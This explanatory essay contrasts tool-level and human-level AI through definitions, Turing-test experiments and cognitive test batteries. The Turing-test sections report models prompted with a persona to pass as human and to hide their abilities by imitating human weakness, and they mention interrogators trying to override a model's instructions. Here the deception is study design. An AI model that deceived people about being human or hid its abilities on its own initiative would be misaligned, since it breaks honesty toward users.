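# Telling Tool-Level AI from Human-Level AI: Tests and Forecast Dates

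## What separates tool-level from human-level AI

Artificial intelligence (AI) is the branch of computing that builds machines for tasks that take thought when a person does them, such as playing chess, translating a letter or finding the fault in a program. Most AI products have been specialised, but an early ambition was to build a machine that could do whatever a person can do with the mind. This was later named artificial general intelligence, or AGI. Mark Gubrud used the phrase in a 1997 paper, and Shane Legg coined it independently in 2001, according to *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind proposal for testing such machines that Legg co-wrote. In Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where’s the Finish Line?*, the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell explains the term's popularity as a reaction by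 some researchers who thought the field had shrunk to projects like Deep Blue, the computer that beat the chess champion Garry Kasparov.

"Human-level AI" means much the same as AGI, a system that matches people across most or all cognitive tasks. "Tool-level AI" has no standard definition, but a workable one is a system that does specified kinds of task, with a person setting the goal and checking the result. "Human-level" describes how much a system can do and how well, while "tool" mostly describes who is in charge. The two terms are therefore not points on a single scale, and a system could fit both at once.

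### Breadth, skill and autonomy

The distinction between tool-level and human-level AI conflates three scales. Breadth is the range of tasks a system can do, skill is how well it does them compared with people, and autonomy is how much it acts without human direction.

Success at a task is much weaker evidence of breadth in a machine than in a person, because a machine can do a job without any thinking even when a person would have to think to do it. Grace (2020) gives the example of toast in *Automated intelligence is not AI*. A person holding bread to a fire watches it and adjusts, while a toaster keeps the bread at the right distance from a predictable heat for the right time. Watching and adjusting would also let the person cook an egg, which the toaster can't do.

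Autonomy is partly a design decision. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (2025) illustrates this with one example system whose model, software tools and surroundings stay the same while the user's role changes over five levels. *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, 2025) adapts the six-level scale that engineers use for self-driving cars. At A.0, a system can act only as its principal (the person or people it works for) dictates. At A.3, it does most tasks alone but needs the principal's input for critical decisions, and at A.5 it does everything without oversight.

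Four familiar kinds of system come out roughly like this:

| System | Breadth | Skill | Autonomy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess engine | One game | Above every human | Low: analyses positions that a person supplies |
| Translation program | One task, on any subject | Good, but uneven across languages | Low: a person supplies the text and uses the result |
| Chatbot | Very wide range of tasks in text | Uneven from task to task | Fairly low: responds when a person asks |
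| Long-running software agent | Wide, within computer work | Depends on the model inside it | Higher: works for long stretches between instructions |

The systems rank differently depending on the column. The chess engine, for example, ranks first on skill and last on breadth. The chatbot and the agent may contain the same language model, a program that has learned from large amounts of text to produce more of it. The agent adds software that gives the model a goal, carries out whatever action the model's output specifies (such as opening a file or running a test), returns the result to the model, and repeats the cycle. OpenAI defines agents as "systems that independently accomplish tasks on your behalf", while Anthropic emphasizes in its definition that the model directs its own process and use of tools. *Defining AI Agents* (Lassiter and Bent, 2026) quotes both definitions as evidence that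 the word has no settled meaning.

The software agent technically meets the definition of a tool, because a person set the goal and a person will check the finished program. But nobody may have looked at the hundreds of steps in between, a difference in autonomy that no measurement of skill would reveal.

### Tool AI and the services view

Holden Karnofsky, then co-executive director of the charity evaluator GiveWell, is usually credited with the idea that even a very capable machine might remain a tool. *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)* (Karnofsky, 2012) explained why GiveWell would not recommend the institute, a small organisation devoted to the dangers of AGI. The institute expected AGI to be an agent that acts to maximise a utility function, a score over outcomes. Karnofsky's counterexample was Google Maps, which plans routes far better than a person. It scores the possible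 routes and displays the best one, and the user is free to ignore it.

Karnofsky made the distinction precise with two short sets of instructions. Both start by calculating which action A would maximise some parameter P, given a data set D. An agent then executes A. A tool instead reports the calculation, including what A is, what it would probably bring about and which other actions scored well. The distinction does not depend on skill or breadth, so a machine more intelligent than any human could run in tool mode. Karnofsky thought this "ought to be our default picture of how AGI will work", since practically all existing software could already run that way.

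The distinction depends on keeping the calculation separate from the execution. Karnofsky considered the objection that scoring the options may require gathering new data, which is itself a kind of action. He replied that a tool can take its data as fixed, recommend gathering more, and perhaps have a short list of safe actions for doing so. This is plainly right for planning a route but less convincing for repairing software, because often the only way to learn whether a repair works is to run the program. The calculation then consists largely of actions, and a list of permitted actions long enough to be useful starts to look like an agent's.

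Other critics accepted that tool AIs were possible but doubted that people would settle for them. The best known is Gwern, who wrote *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*. *Can we evaluate the “tool versus agent” AGI prediction?* summarises his argument that AIs limited to computing in support of humans will be less intelligent and less efficient than agents. Leading companies now sell agents, which supports this claim about what developers will choose to build. The claim does not contradict Karnofsky's point that a general and highly skilled system need not be an agent.

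Eric Drexler, an engineer known for early work on nanotechnology, questioned a different assumption, that general intelligence has to reside in a single system. Drexler (2019), in *Reframing Superintelligence*, starts from services, which Drexler's 2018 talk of the same name defines as tasks that someone wants done in bounded time and with bounded resources. Drexler's example is translation. Knowing history, chemistry and psychology helps a translator, and a translation program might know more about them than any person, but its range of action would still be narrow because its job is only to turn one text into another.

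Drexler argues that a collection of such services could amount to general intelligence because one of the services is developing new services. If advances in AI gradually automate all human tasks, they will also gradually automate the parts of AI research that people still do. The research services can then build new services for whatever the existing ones cannot do. Drexler calls the result comprehensive AI services, and agents are one product among many within it. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 441*, credits Drexler with seeing, before ChatGPT, that powerful AI would first reach people as a collection of improving services.

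Drexler has separate services, guided by people, share the work of developing new ones. A sceptic will suspect that this work still relies on a general agent. It involves interpreting vague requests, modelling what people care about, proposing designs, testing them and monitoring the results, and a system that did all of this alone would be hard to tell from an AGI. Whether the work splits so cleanly is an empirical question. If it does, testing becomes awkward, because no single program might ever match a person even when the collection does. Burnell and colleagues recommend testing the whole system, including built-in tools, but concede that the intelligence credited to a model then depends on the software around it.

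### Levels of AGI, and AGI as a combination

Breadth, skill and autonomy don't have to be reduced to one yes-or-no question. "Levels of AGI" (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2023), a Google DeepMind paper also titled *Position*, sorts systems on a grid of performance against generality. The examples below come from the paper and date from 2023.

| Level | Performance | Narrow example | General example |
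|---|---|---|---|
| 0, No AI | None | Calculator software | Online marketplaces for human piecework |
| 1, Emerging | Equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled human | Simple rule-based systems | ChatGPT |
| 2, Competent | At least the 50th percentile of skilled adults | Siri | None yet |
| 3, Expert | At least the 90th percentile | Grammarly | None yet |
| 4, Exceptional | At least the 99th percentile | Deep Blue | None yet |
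| 5, Superhuman | Better than all humans | Stockfish, a chess engine | None yet |

A system must reach the stated performance on most cognitive tasks to earn a general rating. The chatbots of 2023 wrote short essays at the Competent level but did mathematics at the Emerging level, so Morris and colleagues put them at Level 1 overall. They consider "Competent AGI" the best match for most earlier definitions of AGI. The rating depends only on whether a system can do the tasks, not on how it does them or whether anyone has put it to use.

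The breadth axis has only two columns, narrow and general, while the skill axis is finely graded. As a result, a program that plays one game and a program that translates texts on every subject both count as narrow. Morris and colleagues say they have not settled which tasks make up generality, or what share of them a system must master.

Morris and colleagues rate autonomy on a separate scale, from Level 0, where a human does everything, through "AI as a Tool", "Consultant", "Collaborator" and "Expert" to "AI as an Agent" at Level 5. At the tool level, a person fully controls the task and uses AI to automate mundane parts of it, such as reading a sign with a translation app. Asking a chatbot to summarise documents is one level up, under "Consultant". Training against a chess program counts as "Collaborator", even though the program only plays chess, because the scale describes the relationship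 between person and machine. Greater ability makes higher levels possible, but people can still choose a lower one. A "tool" is therefore a way of using a system, and a person could use an AGI as one.

In the executive summary of the 2025 essay *Keep the Future Human*, the physicist Anthony Aguirre reads the letters A-G-I as autonomy, generality and intelligence, and uses the term only for systems that combine all three at or above the level of the most capable humans. "Tool AI" is capable AI that lacks this triple combination and stays under human control. Aguirre wants governments to prevent AGI, defined this way, from being built, and holds that the combination is what would allow machines to replace people wholesale.

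Morris and colleagues would call a general, expert machine that acts only on request an AGI. Karnofsky would call it a "tool-AGI", and Aguirre would not consider it AGI at all. Aguirre's definition requires autonomy, as does OpenAI's charter, which defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". An exam that presents one question at a time might therefore establish that a system is AGI by Morris and colleagues' definition, but even a perfect score could not do so by Aguirre's.

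### The five parts of a criterion

To become a test, each of these definitions needs an operational criterion, a rule that turns the concept into an observation. The rule must specify the tasks, the humans used for comparison, the passing threshold, the conditions (including cost) and the judge. Everyday claims omit most of these. For example, Aguilera Briones (2026) notes in *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* that "better than the average human at cognitive tasks" does not specify which humans, which tasks, or what conditions of access and effort.

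Burnell and colleagues' protocol for comparing AI with people specifies the tasks, the human sample and the threshold. The tasks cover ten mental faculties, from perception to social cognition, and stay private so that no system can have trained on the answers. The sample is demographically representative of adults with at least an upper secondary education. They describe two possible thresholds, scoring above the sample's median on all ten faculties or reaching its 99th percentile on all ten. People and machines get the same instructions, answer in the same format and have access to the same tools. An independent third party audits the tasks and results. This arrangement is more demanding than the Turing test, in which a human judge tries to tell human from machine in conversation.

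Definitions of human-level AI differ in how they treat cost. Burnell and colleagues set no limit on it, and they measure speed separately, although they observe that a system which fixes a bug in one minute is much more useful than one which takes six hours. Expert surveys include cost. Their usual term, high-level machine intelligence, means that unaided machines do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. The definition in OpenAI's contract with Microsoft is purely financial. Leaked documents reportedly give it as AI that earns OpenAI $100 billion. Keep the Future Human's chapter *What are AGI and superintelligence?* cites this definition as a sign of how vague the term has become. It does set an exact threshold that could be checked against financial accounts, but it doesn't mention tasks or compare AI with humans.

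Changing one part of a test can reverse the result. Suppose a program has to beat the median person in a comparison group to pass, and it drafts contracts better than 95% of adults but better than only 30% of contract lawyers. It would pass when compared with adults but not with contract lawyers, even if the drafts, conditions and judge stayed the same.

Real classifications also depend on whom the AI is compared with. Aguirre's chapter lists o1 and Claude 3.5, language models from 2024, as "human-competitive" because they perform tasks at the level of an average person and sometimes above it. It gives "weak" AGI as a related term. The same models fall short when compared with a top expert. For its "expert-competitive" class, the chapter offers only a tentative example, the later model o3 with added tools, and only for mathematics, programming and some hard sciences. It gives no examples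 of full AGI, which also requires autonomy, though o1 would fail on expertise alone. No human would meet that standard either, as Aguirre acknowledges, since nobody is a top expert in everything. Because people's abilities differ so much, it is also disputed whether "human-level" is a useful threshold.

The group an AI is compared with can also change unannounced. In their grid, Morris and colleagues compare AI with unskilled humans at the Emerging level and with adults who have the relevant skill at every higher level. Yet they rate the image generator DALL-E 2 as Expert because its pictures are better than most people can draw, and most people are not illustrators. The Expert level requires matching the 90th percentile of skilled adults, and by that standard DALL-E 2 might well have received a lower rating.

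### How to read a forecast date

A forecast date for human-level AI summarises a curve that gives, for each year, the forecaster's probability that the event will have happened by then. The curve can only rise, and it may never reach 100%, because the event may never happen. The median forecast is the year in which the curve reaches 50%, and the lower and upper quartiles are the years in which it reaches 25% and 75%. A median of 2035 with quartiles of 2030 and 2055 (invented figures) thus leaves a one-in-four chance that the event comes after 2055 or not at all, which a reader cannot tell from "AGI by 2035" alone. Aguirre reported in 2025 that forecasters with good records gave AGI "by some definition" a 25% chance within one to two years and a 50% chance within two to five. The source was a pair of questions on the forecasting site Metaculus, for "weak" and "full" AGI, which may be why both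 figures are ranges. Such questions carry resolution criteria, the written conditions under which the organisers will declare the event to have happened, and a forecast date applies only to those conditions. Their wording can change the date by decades. In the expert survey that Aguilera Briones cites, the median is 2047 for machines that do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and 2116 for the full automation of labour.

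## Tests by conversation with human judges

The oldest operational criterion for human-level AI is a conversation. In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950), Alan Turing replaced the question "Can machines think?" with a game, because settling the question by the ordinary meaning of the words would amount to taking an opinion poll.

### The imitation game

In the first version of Turing's game, a man and a woman sit in one room and an interrogator, who knows them only as X and Y, sits in another. The interrogator questions both, reads their typed answers, and says which is the woman. The man tries to mislead the interrogator, and the woman tries to help. Turing then replaces the man with a machine and asks whether the interrogator will be wrong as often as before. Further on in the paper, he pits a machine against a man. Most later tests follow that version, with a judge exchanging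 text with one person and one machine, both of which claim to be the person.

The game's standard compares how often a machine and a human player deceive the interrogator. Turing used a lower standard in his forecast. He wrote that in about fifty years, computers with a storage capacity of about a billion binary digits would play so well that an average interrogator would have no more than a 70% chance of a correct identification after five minutes. Since guessing gives 50%, he was predicting a machine that judges would still usually identify. In a 1952 BBC discussion, he said it would take at least a hundred years before a machine stood a chance in a harder version with no questions barred.

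### The Loebner Prize and Eugene Goostman

Hugh Loebner paid for an annual contest that ran from 1991 to 2019, in which judges chatted with programs and with hidden people. The most human-seeming program each year won bronze. Silver required passing in text alone, which under the later rules meant fooling half the judges, and gold also required sound and pictures. Questions on Metaculus later used the silver level. No program ever won silver or gold. According to Jones and Bergen's *Does GPT-4 pass the Turing test?* (2023), the judges were experts, which may be part of the reason.

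The Loebner Prize's bronze medals persuaded few people, because the best entrant in each contest won one however badly it performed. The first winner succeeded partly by imitating human typing errors. Scores from different contests are hard to compare because the organisers limited each conversation to a single topic until 1995, and the time allowed varied from five minutes in 2003 to more than twenty in the following years.

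Eugene Goostman was a chatbot that played a 13-year-old boy from Odesa with English as a second language. His age and limited English gave judges a reason to forgive bad answers. At a 2014 event the chatbot convinced 33% of the judges, and the organisers announced that it had passed the Turing test. They took their 30% pass mark from Turing, although he had offered the figure as a prediction about the year 2000. The inventor Ray Kurzweil posted a transcript and found the program lacking. His verdict carries some weight because he had bet that a machine would pass by 2029, and a real pass would have helped him win. *How hard should the Turing test be?* (2014) reports that he expected a long period of dubious claims.

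### Jones and Bergen's three-party experiment

Jones and Bergen (2026) provide much better evidence in *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test*, first circulated in 2025. They recruited 126 psychology undergraduates at UC San Diego and 158 paid online workers from Prolific. Each participant played eight rounds, four as interrogator and four as the human witness. The interrogator chatted by text with a person and a machine at the same time on a split screen, and after at most five minutes chose which was the person. The analysis covers 1,023 games, with a median of eight messages per conversation.

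The machines were three language models and ELIZA, a 1960s chatbot that picks out keywords and turns the user's sentences into questions. Jones and Bergen used a basic prompt to tell the models that they were in a Turing test and should convince the interrogator that they were human. It also included some recent news and details of the game. A longer "persona" prompt added instructions to act as a young, introverted person who knows internet culture and uses slang. Jones and Bergen had chosen this prompt from five candidates in a trial run.

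The win rate is the share of games in which the interrogator picked the machine as the human.

| Machine | Undergraduates | Prolific workers | Both groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5, persona | 69% | 76% | 73% |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B, persona | 45% | 65% | 56% |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B, basic prompt | 26% | 47% | 38% |
| GPT-4.5, basic prompt | 28% | 42% | 36% |
| ELIZA | 18% | 27% | 23% |
| GPT-4o, basic prompt | 17% | 25% | 21% |

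A machine that interrogators cannot tell from a person should win half its games. Any machine would also win half if interrogators were only guessing, so the test included ELIZA to rule that out. Interrogators judged GPT-4.5 with the persona to be the human nearly three times in four, well above the half expected if they could not tell it from the real person. Jones and Bergen's explanation is that interrogators compare each witness with their own ideas of a human and an AI, and a machine can fit their idea of a human better than an actual person does.

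They then ran 396 more games, each lasting a full 15 minutes, with 205 Prolific workers. They used GPT-5 because OpenAI had withdrawn GPT-4.5. With the persona prompt, GPT-5 won 59% of its games and LLaMa won 56%. ELIZA's win rate fell to 17%.

### Tests in other languages and media

All of those games were in English, and the researchers supplied the persona. In *Cultural Competence in Context*, Segersven and Henttonen (2026) instead ran the test in Finnish and had the model, ChatGPT 5.2, write its own role prompt from a description of the experiment. They predicted that the model would fail, since models see less Finnish in training and everyday Finnish differs a good deal from the written language. In 36 games, the judges' final verdicts were 17 right, 16 wrong and 3 undecided. Colloquial Finnish misled the judges, who cited it as a sign of a human in 23 of their round-by-round assessments,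 only 2 of which were correct.

In other tests, judges could usually tell the model from the person. When experimenters followed Turing's instructions closely and set no time limit, only one participant mistook the language model for the person. Jones and Bergen mention earlier three-party tests in which interrogators identified older models more than 90% of the time. Differences in models and prompts probably explain some of the disagreement.

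Speech was harder to fake than text in early 2026. In *Human or Machine?* (2026), human judges classified about 84% of spoken human–machine dialogues correctly. Video may be getting easier to fake. In October 2026 the company Tavus announced that 26 of 54 people (48%) had mistaken its new model for a human on a video call, compared with 2.4% for the previous system, as 上观新闻 reported in *AI首次通过“视频图灵测试”，半数人被骗* (2026). But Tavus tested its own product, and the calls lasted one minute.

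In *Turing-like tests for language and vision demonstrate a narrowing gap*, Zhang, Pavarino and colleagues (2026) went beyond conversation. They compared 37 AI systems with 636 people on six tasks, including word association, image captioning and estimating colours, and collected 72,191 judgements. They found that the gap between AI and people was narrowing, a weaker result than Jones and Bergen's.

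### How the pass mark, the judges and the length decide the result

With the basic prompt, GPT-4.5 and LLaMa scored 36% and 38%, enough to pass by the 30% standard of the Goostman event but short of 50%. ELIZA, a program with no knowledge of anything, came within three points of 30% among the Prolific workers.

Researchers now usually count a test as passed when the judges' accuracy is not significantly better than chance. This makes passing easier in small studies, where a real difference is harder to detect. LLaMa's 45% among undergraduates counts as a pass under this rule. The Finnish result is even less certain, because with only 36 verdicts, the 95% confidence interval for the judges' accuracy runs from about one third to about two thirds.

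When the judge talks to only one witness, a machine's score should be compared with the score for real people rather than with 50%, because judges often take real people for machines. In the public test that Jones and Bergen ran for *Does GPT-4 pass the Turing test?*, the best version of GPT-4 passed as human in 49.7% of games, while real people did so in only 66%. In an earlier online game, players recognised 73% of the humans they met. In the speech experiment, judges were right about only 70% of the dialogues between two humans. At the first Loebner Prize, three judges took a Shakespeare enthusiast for a computer, one of them because they thought no human would know so much. The Tavus figure of 48% means little without a matching figure for people.

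The choice of judges matters about as much. LLaMa with the persona won 65% of its games against Prolific workers and 45% against undergraduates, who could ask a fellow student about campus slang and lunch spots. Most interrogators made small talk. Those who typed nonsense or tried to override the model's instructions were the most accurate, but there were few of them, and they may have been better judges anyway. It is unclear whether expertise helps. In the 2023 test, people who knew more about language models and had played more games were more accurate, but the later experiments showed no consistent effect of knowledge. Jones and Bergen leave recruiting experts and running games of an hour or more to future work.

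Extra time seems to help interrogators somewhat. Among Prolific workers, LLaMa's win rate was 65% at five minutes and 56% at fifteen, and ELIZA's was 27% and 17%. Each drop is small enough to be chance, but both are in the same direction. Minutes are a poor measure of how much conversation took place, however. The Finnish games lasted between 30 and 100 minutes, but judges asked an average of only five questions, while in a 15-minute game in Jones and Bergen's rerun, the interrogator sent each witness about eleven messages. Having more text to read may not help much. In *The Collective Turing Test* (2025), participants tried to tell a human group discussion from an AI-generated one, and the length of the discussion had no significant overall effect.

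### The Kurzweil–Kapor bet

In 2002 the software entrepreneur Mitchell Kapor bet Kurzweil that no machine would pass a much stricter version of the Turing test by 2029. The $20,000 stake goes to the winner's chosen charity, either the Electronic Frontier Foundation or the Kurzweil Foundation, according to Kapor and Kurzweil's *Bet 1* (2002).

KurzweilAI's *A Wager on the Turing Test* (2002) gives the rules of the wager. A committee picks three judges and three human "foils" whom the judges do not know. Each judge interviews the computer and each foil by text for two hours, which makes 24 hours of interviews in all. All four candidates may invent a life story. The computer must convince at least two of the three judges that it is human. The judges also rank the candidates from least to most human, and the computer's median rank must equal or beat that of at least two foils.

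A two-hour conversation is demanding, but three judges are a small sample. If each judge independently takes a candidate for human with probability *p*, the chance of convincing at least two of them is 3*p*² − 2*p*³. That chance is 13% at ELIZA's five-minute rate of 23%, and 82% at GPT-4.5's rate of 73%. These rates are rough guides, since they come from short games in which the interrogator had to choose between two witnesses. A real person, judged human at the 66% rate from the 2023 test, would fail more than one time in four. The rules require at least three trials per session, which would reduce the role of luck, but they don't specify how many the computer has to win.

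Jones and Bergen's results don't settle the bet, which runs to the end of 2029. In October 2025, forecasters on Barnett's Metaculus question, *Before 2030, will an AI complete the Turing Test* (2020), put the chance at 85%.

### Searle's room and Block's table

Suppose a machine passes the strictest version anyone can devise. Two philosophers have argued that this would still not show it to be intelligent.

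John Searle's 1980 paper *Minds, Brains, and Programs* describes someone who reads no Chinese, alone in a room with an English rulebook. When notes in Chinese come in, the occupant looks up the shapes, copies out the characters the rulebook prescribes and sends them back. People outside think they are corresponding with a native speaker, but the occupant understands none of the notes. Searle holds that a computer running a program does no more than the occupant does, and that running a program therefore can't be enough for understanding.

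The best-known reply to Searle's Chinese room argument is that the person in the room is only a component, like a computer's processor, and that the whole system of person, rulebook and notes understands Chinese. Searle answered that the person could memorise the rulebook and work outside the room, and still wouldn't understand a word of Chinese. His critics can say that there would then be two systems in one head, one of which knows Chinese, and neither side has an experiment that would persuade the other. Turing held that if people cannot tell a machine from a human, they have no grounds for crediting only the human with intelligence.

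We can decide whether a machine is human-level without resolving much of this. Definitions such as Morris and colleagues' concern which tasks a system can do, and if a room answered every question as well as a Chinese speaker, it would do those tasks whether or not anything in it understood Chinese. Searle's argument is a problem for anyone who treats passing the test as proof of thought. Segersven and Henttonen add that dismissing fluent conversation as mere mimicry underrates the competence it takes, which people normally acquire by living in a community for years. That point is fair, but Searle could accept it without giving up his argument.

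Ned Block's 1981 objection is about how the machine produces its answers. He described a machine that stores a table of every sensible conversation of a given length. At each turn, it finds the conversation so far in the table and prints the next line. It would pass any test of that length, but all the intelligence in its answers would belong to the people who wrote the table.

The usual reply is that no one could build Block's lookup table, but that depends heavily on the length of the test. Suppose the judge chooses each message from only 1,000 possibilities. A typical five-minute conversation in Jones and Bergen's experiment had about four messages from the interrogator, so the table would need about 1,000⁴, or 10¹², replies, which a data centre could store. The 15-minute version, with eleven messages, would need 10³³. Two hours at the same pace would need about 10²⁶⁴, far more than the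 roughly 10⁸⁰ atoms in the observable universe. LLaMa-3.1-405B has 405 billion adjustable numbers, fewer than the replies in even the smallest of these tables, so it cannot be looking up whole conversations. Block's argument against *defining* intelligence by behaviour still holds, because it only requires the table to be possible in principle. But for machines that people can actually build, a long conversation is still good evidence of intelligence, and much better evidence than a short one.

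### Imitating human weakness

A different complaint is that the test rewards a machine for hiding what it can do, since one that did hard arithmetic instantly and correctly would reveal that it was a machine. Turing expected this, and in a sample dialogue in his 1950 paper, the player asked to add 34,957 and 70,764 waits about thirty seconds and answers 105,621, which is wrong by a hundred.

Jones and Bergen's results support the complaint. The persona prompt doubled GPT-4.5's win rate, from 36% to 73%, without making the model any more capable. GPT-4o with the basic prompt did no better than ELIZA, although it could write working programs and ELIZA could only rearrange sentences. Interrogators tested knowledge or reasoning in only 12% of games, and when they did consider knowledge, not knowing something was one of the better signs of a human.

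They reply that the three-party format limits what tricks can achieve. The machine competes against a real person in every game, and to reach 50% it has to seem more human than that person half the time. They therefore argue that a model cannot succeed on superficial tricks alone, though it can fail for superficial reasons. ELIZA's 23% gives some idea of how far tricks alone can go. However, the reply is weaker than it sounds, because the result depends a good deal on what interrogators ask. If most of them make small talk and judge by writing style, a machine needs to be good at small talk and style.

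Bergen accepts much of this, saying in UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans* that the test increasingly measures "humanlikeness". A pass is direct evidence that a machine can replace a stranger in a short text conversation without the other person noticing, which matters for fraud and for jobs made up of such exchanges. It is poor evidence about work that takes a day, or about any skill the judge did not think to probe. A tool can also pass. Researchers set GPT-4.5's goal, wrote its character and checked the result in the test where it beat the San Diego undergraduates.

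## Batteries of examinations and cognitive tests

A battery is a group of tests covering different abilities chosen in advance, whereas the judge in a Turing test learns only about the skills he or she thinks to probe. To use a battery as a criterion for human-level AI, its designers have to choose the abilities, a test for each one, the humans who set the standard, and a way to combine the scores into a verdict.

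None of these choices has an obvious answer. On the human standard, Todd's *Do we already have AGI?* gives a reason to compare machines with skilled adults, as Morris and colleagues mostly do: employers fill most jobs with specialists, not people picked at random. The rule for combining scores can change a model's result from 57% to zero.

### The ten domains of *A Definition of AGI*

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines AGI as an AI whose mental abilities are at least as broad and strong as those of a "well-educated adult". Its list of abilities comes from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory of human intelligence. The theory rests on factor analysis, a statistical method for finding which test scores rise and fall together across many people. A century of such studies has produced a hierarchy with general intelligence at the top, broad abilities such as reasoning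 and memory below it, and dozens of narrow abilities, such as scanning a maze for the way out, at the bottom. Most major IQ tests now follow this scheme.

Borrowing the list from psychology keeps researchers from choosing abilities because machines have or lack them. But factor analysis can only find abilities on which people differ, so it misses anything that nearly every adult does equally well, even though a machine may be unable to do it.

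Hendrycks and colleagues score models on ten domains worth 10 points each, so a perfect score is 100%. The table shows their results for two OpenAI models, GPT-4 from 2023 and GPT-5 from 2025.

| Domain | Example of a task | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | Say what happens to a glass bottle dropped on concrete | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | Find the typing errors in a passage | 6 | 10 |
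| Mathematics | Solve a problem in calculus | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | Work out an unstated sorting rule from feedback | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | Add a number to a short list, then reverse the list | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | Summarise the ending of a draft read yesterday | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | List uses for a pencil; avoid inventing facts | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | Pick out the shape that matches a rotated one | 0 | 4 |
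| Auditory processing | Transcribe a talk; repeat a rhythm | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | React to a signal; copy text against the clock | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | | **27** | **57** |

A third of the 30-point gain came from sight and hearing, in which GPT-4 had scored zero. GPT-5 has 29 of the 30 points available for knowledge, literacy and mathematics, but 28 of the other 70, so its total depends heavily on the weights. If those three school-like domains counted for half the score instead of 30%, GPT-5 would have 68%. Hendrycks and colleagues chose equal weights to reward breadth, and they accept that other weights would be reasonable.

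The scheme lists tasks rather than fixed questions. Anyone can grade a model by hand with the best tests available at the time, and rephrase questions to catch a model that has memorised the answers. This makes the scheme harder for developers to train for than an ordinary benchmark. Hendrycks and colleagues acknowledge that it also means two graders can reach different totals.

The "well-educated adult" that *A Definition of AGI* uses as its standard is an unusual person. Its social science tests are five Advanced Placement exams, which American secondary-school pupils take for college credit, in subjects from psychology to comparative government. Sample questions elsewhere in the battery cover the molecular geometry of sulfur tetrafluoride and the use of contrapposto in ancient sculpture. Many pupils pass one or two such exams, but few adults could pass them all. Hendrycks and colleagues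 say that 100% represents someone who has mastered every tested dimension, not someone with a college degree. They describe this standard but give no scores from a sample of graduates, so it is unclear how far below 100% an ordinary graduate would fall. Burnell and colleagues similarly argue that earlier attempts to measure progress towards AGI lack robust comparisons with human performance.

### The zero for long-term memory

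GPT-4 and GPT-5 both scored zero for storing new memories, on everyday tasks such as giving the name of someone met yesterday, recalling a grocery list, and formatting a balance sheet to a standard agreed earlier in the week. Training fixes a language model's weights, the numbers that determine its output, and an ordinary conversation doesn't change them, so the model keeps nothing from the conversation after it ends.

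Developers compensate for this by adding notes from earlier sessions to the text the model reads, or by letting it search a database. Hendrycks and colleagues call such workarounds "capability contortions". They argue that processing long texts takes a lot of computation, and that adding notes fails for work that builds up over days or weeks. A database search retrieves facts but cannot replace learning from experience. They suggest a module that keeps adjusting the model's weights while the model works.

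However, their tests measure behaviour, and a chatbot that saves notes could produce the grocery list on request. There seems to be little reason to mark the answer down because it came from a file. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) compares testing a tool-using model without its tools to measuring a literate person's intelligence while forbidding them to write. But notes are a better substitute for remembering facts than for acquiring a skill, so the disagreement matters most for jobs that people learn by practice.

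The 57% score is for a model more than a year old. In August 2026, the project page kept by Hendrycks and colleagues still listed only GPT-4 and GPT-5, and nobody seems to have published a score for a 2026 model on the same scheme.

### How the averaging rule changes the score

A system that scores 100% in nine domains and zero in the tenth averages 90%, but a rule that takes the lowest score gives it zero. Two other rules are generally stricter than the average and more lenient than the lowest-score rule. The geometric mean is the tenth root of the product of the ten scores, and the harmonic mean is ten divided by the sum of their reciprocals.

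| Ten domain scores | Average | Geometric mean | Harmonic mean | Lowest score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nine at 100%, one at 0% | 90% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Nine at 100%, one at 10% | 91% | 79% | 53% | 10% |
| All ten at 90% | 90% | 90% | 90% | 90% |

An average lets a high score in one ability fully compensate for a low score in another, so ten points gained in mathematics cancel ten points lost in memory, even if the loss reduces the memory score to zero. Taking the lowest score allows no compensation and ignores all progress outside the weakest domain. The other two means allow some compensation until a score gets close to zero.

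Hendrycks and colleagues use the average but warn against relying on it. They give almost the same example, a system that scores 90% overall but zero for memory storage, and say it would have a form of amnesia. They recommend publishing all ten scores along with the total.

Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, proposes to change the calculation instead. Fourati's argument is that human abilities depend on one another (reasoning needs working memory, for example), so a severe weakness limits the whole mind in the way that the weakest part limits an engine. The proposal uses a family of means with an adjustable exponent *p*:

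M(*p*) = ((*s*₁^*p* + … + *s*ₙ^*p*) / *n*)^(1/*p*)

Here the *s* values are the domain scores and *n* is the number of domains. M(*p*) is the ordinary average when *p* is 1 and the harmonic mean when *p* is −1. It approaches the geometric mean as *p* approaches 0, and the lowest score as *p* falls towards minus infinity. Fourati calculates M(*p*) for values of *p* between −1 and 1 and averages the results. This lowers GPT-5's score from 58%, its total in an earlier version of the Hendrycks paper, to 24%, and GPT-4's from 27% to 7%.

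The 24% depends partly on an arbitrary choice. GPT-5's zero for memory should make its geometric mean zero, but Fourati reports 16% because the formula replaces any zero with one millionth. Using one billionth, which is also practically zero, would have cut the 16% to about 8%. The method is also very sensitive near zero. Fourati imagines a successor to GPT-5 that scores 30% on memory storage and is otherwise unchanged. On the published domain scores, its average would rise only from 57% to 60%, while its geometric mean would jump from zero to 54%. Fourati points out that 24% is close to GPT-5's score of 10–18% on ARC-AGI-2, a set of abstract puzzles, but the two scales are unrelated, so there is no particular reason to expect the percentages to agree.

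The stricter rules also give wrong results for some people. A blind historian would score close to zero for visual processing, so taking the lowest score would rate the historian's general intelligence close to zero too. People can make up for missing abilities, and so can language models when they use notes in place of memory. How well this works depends on the ability and the job, which is a good reason to prefer the ten separate scores to any total.

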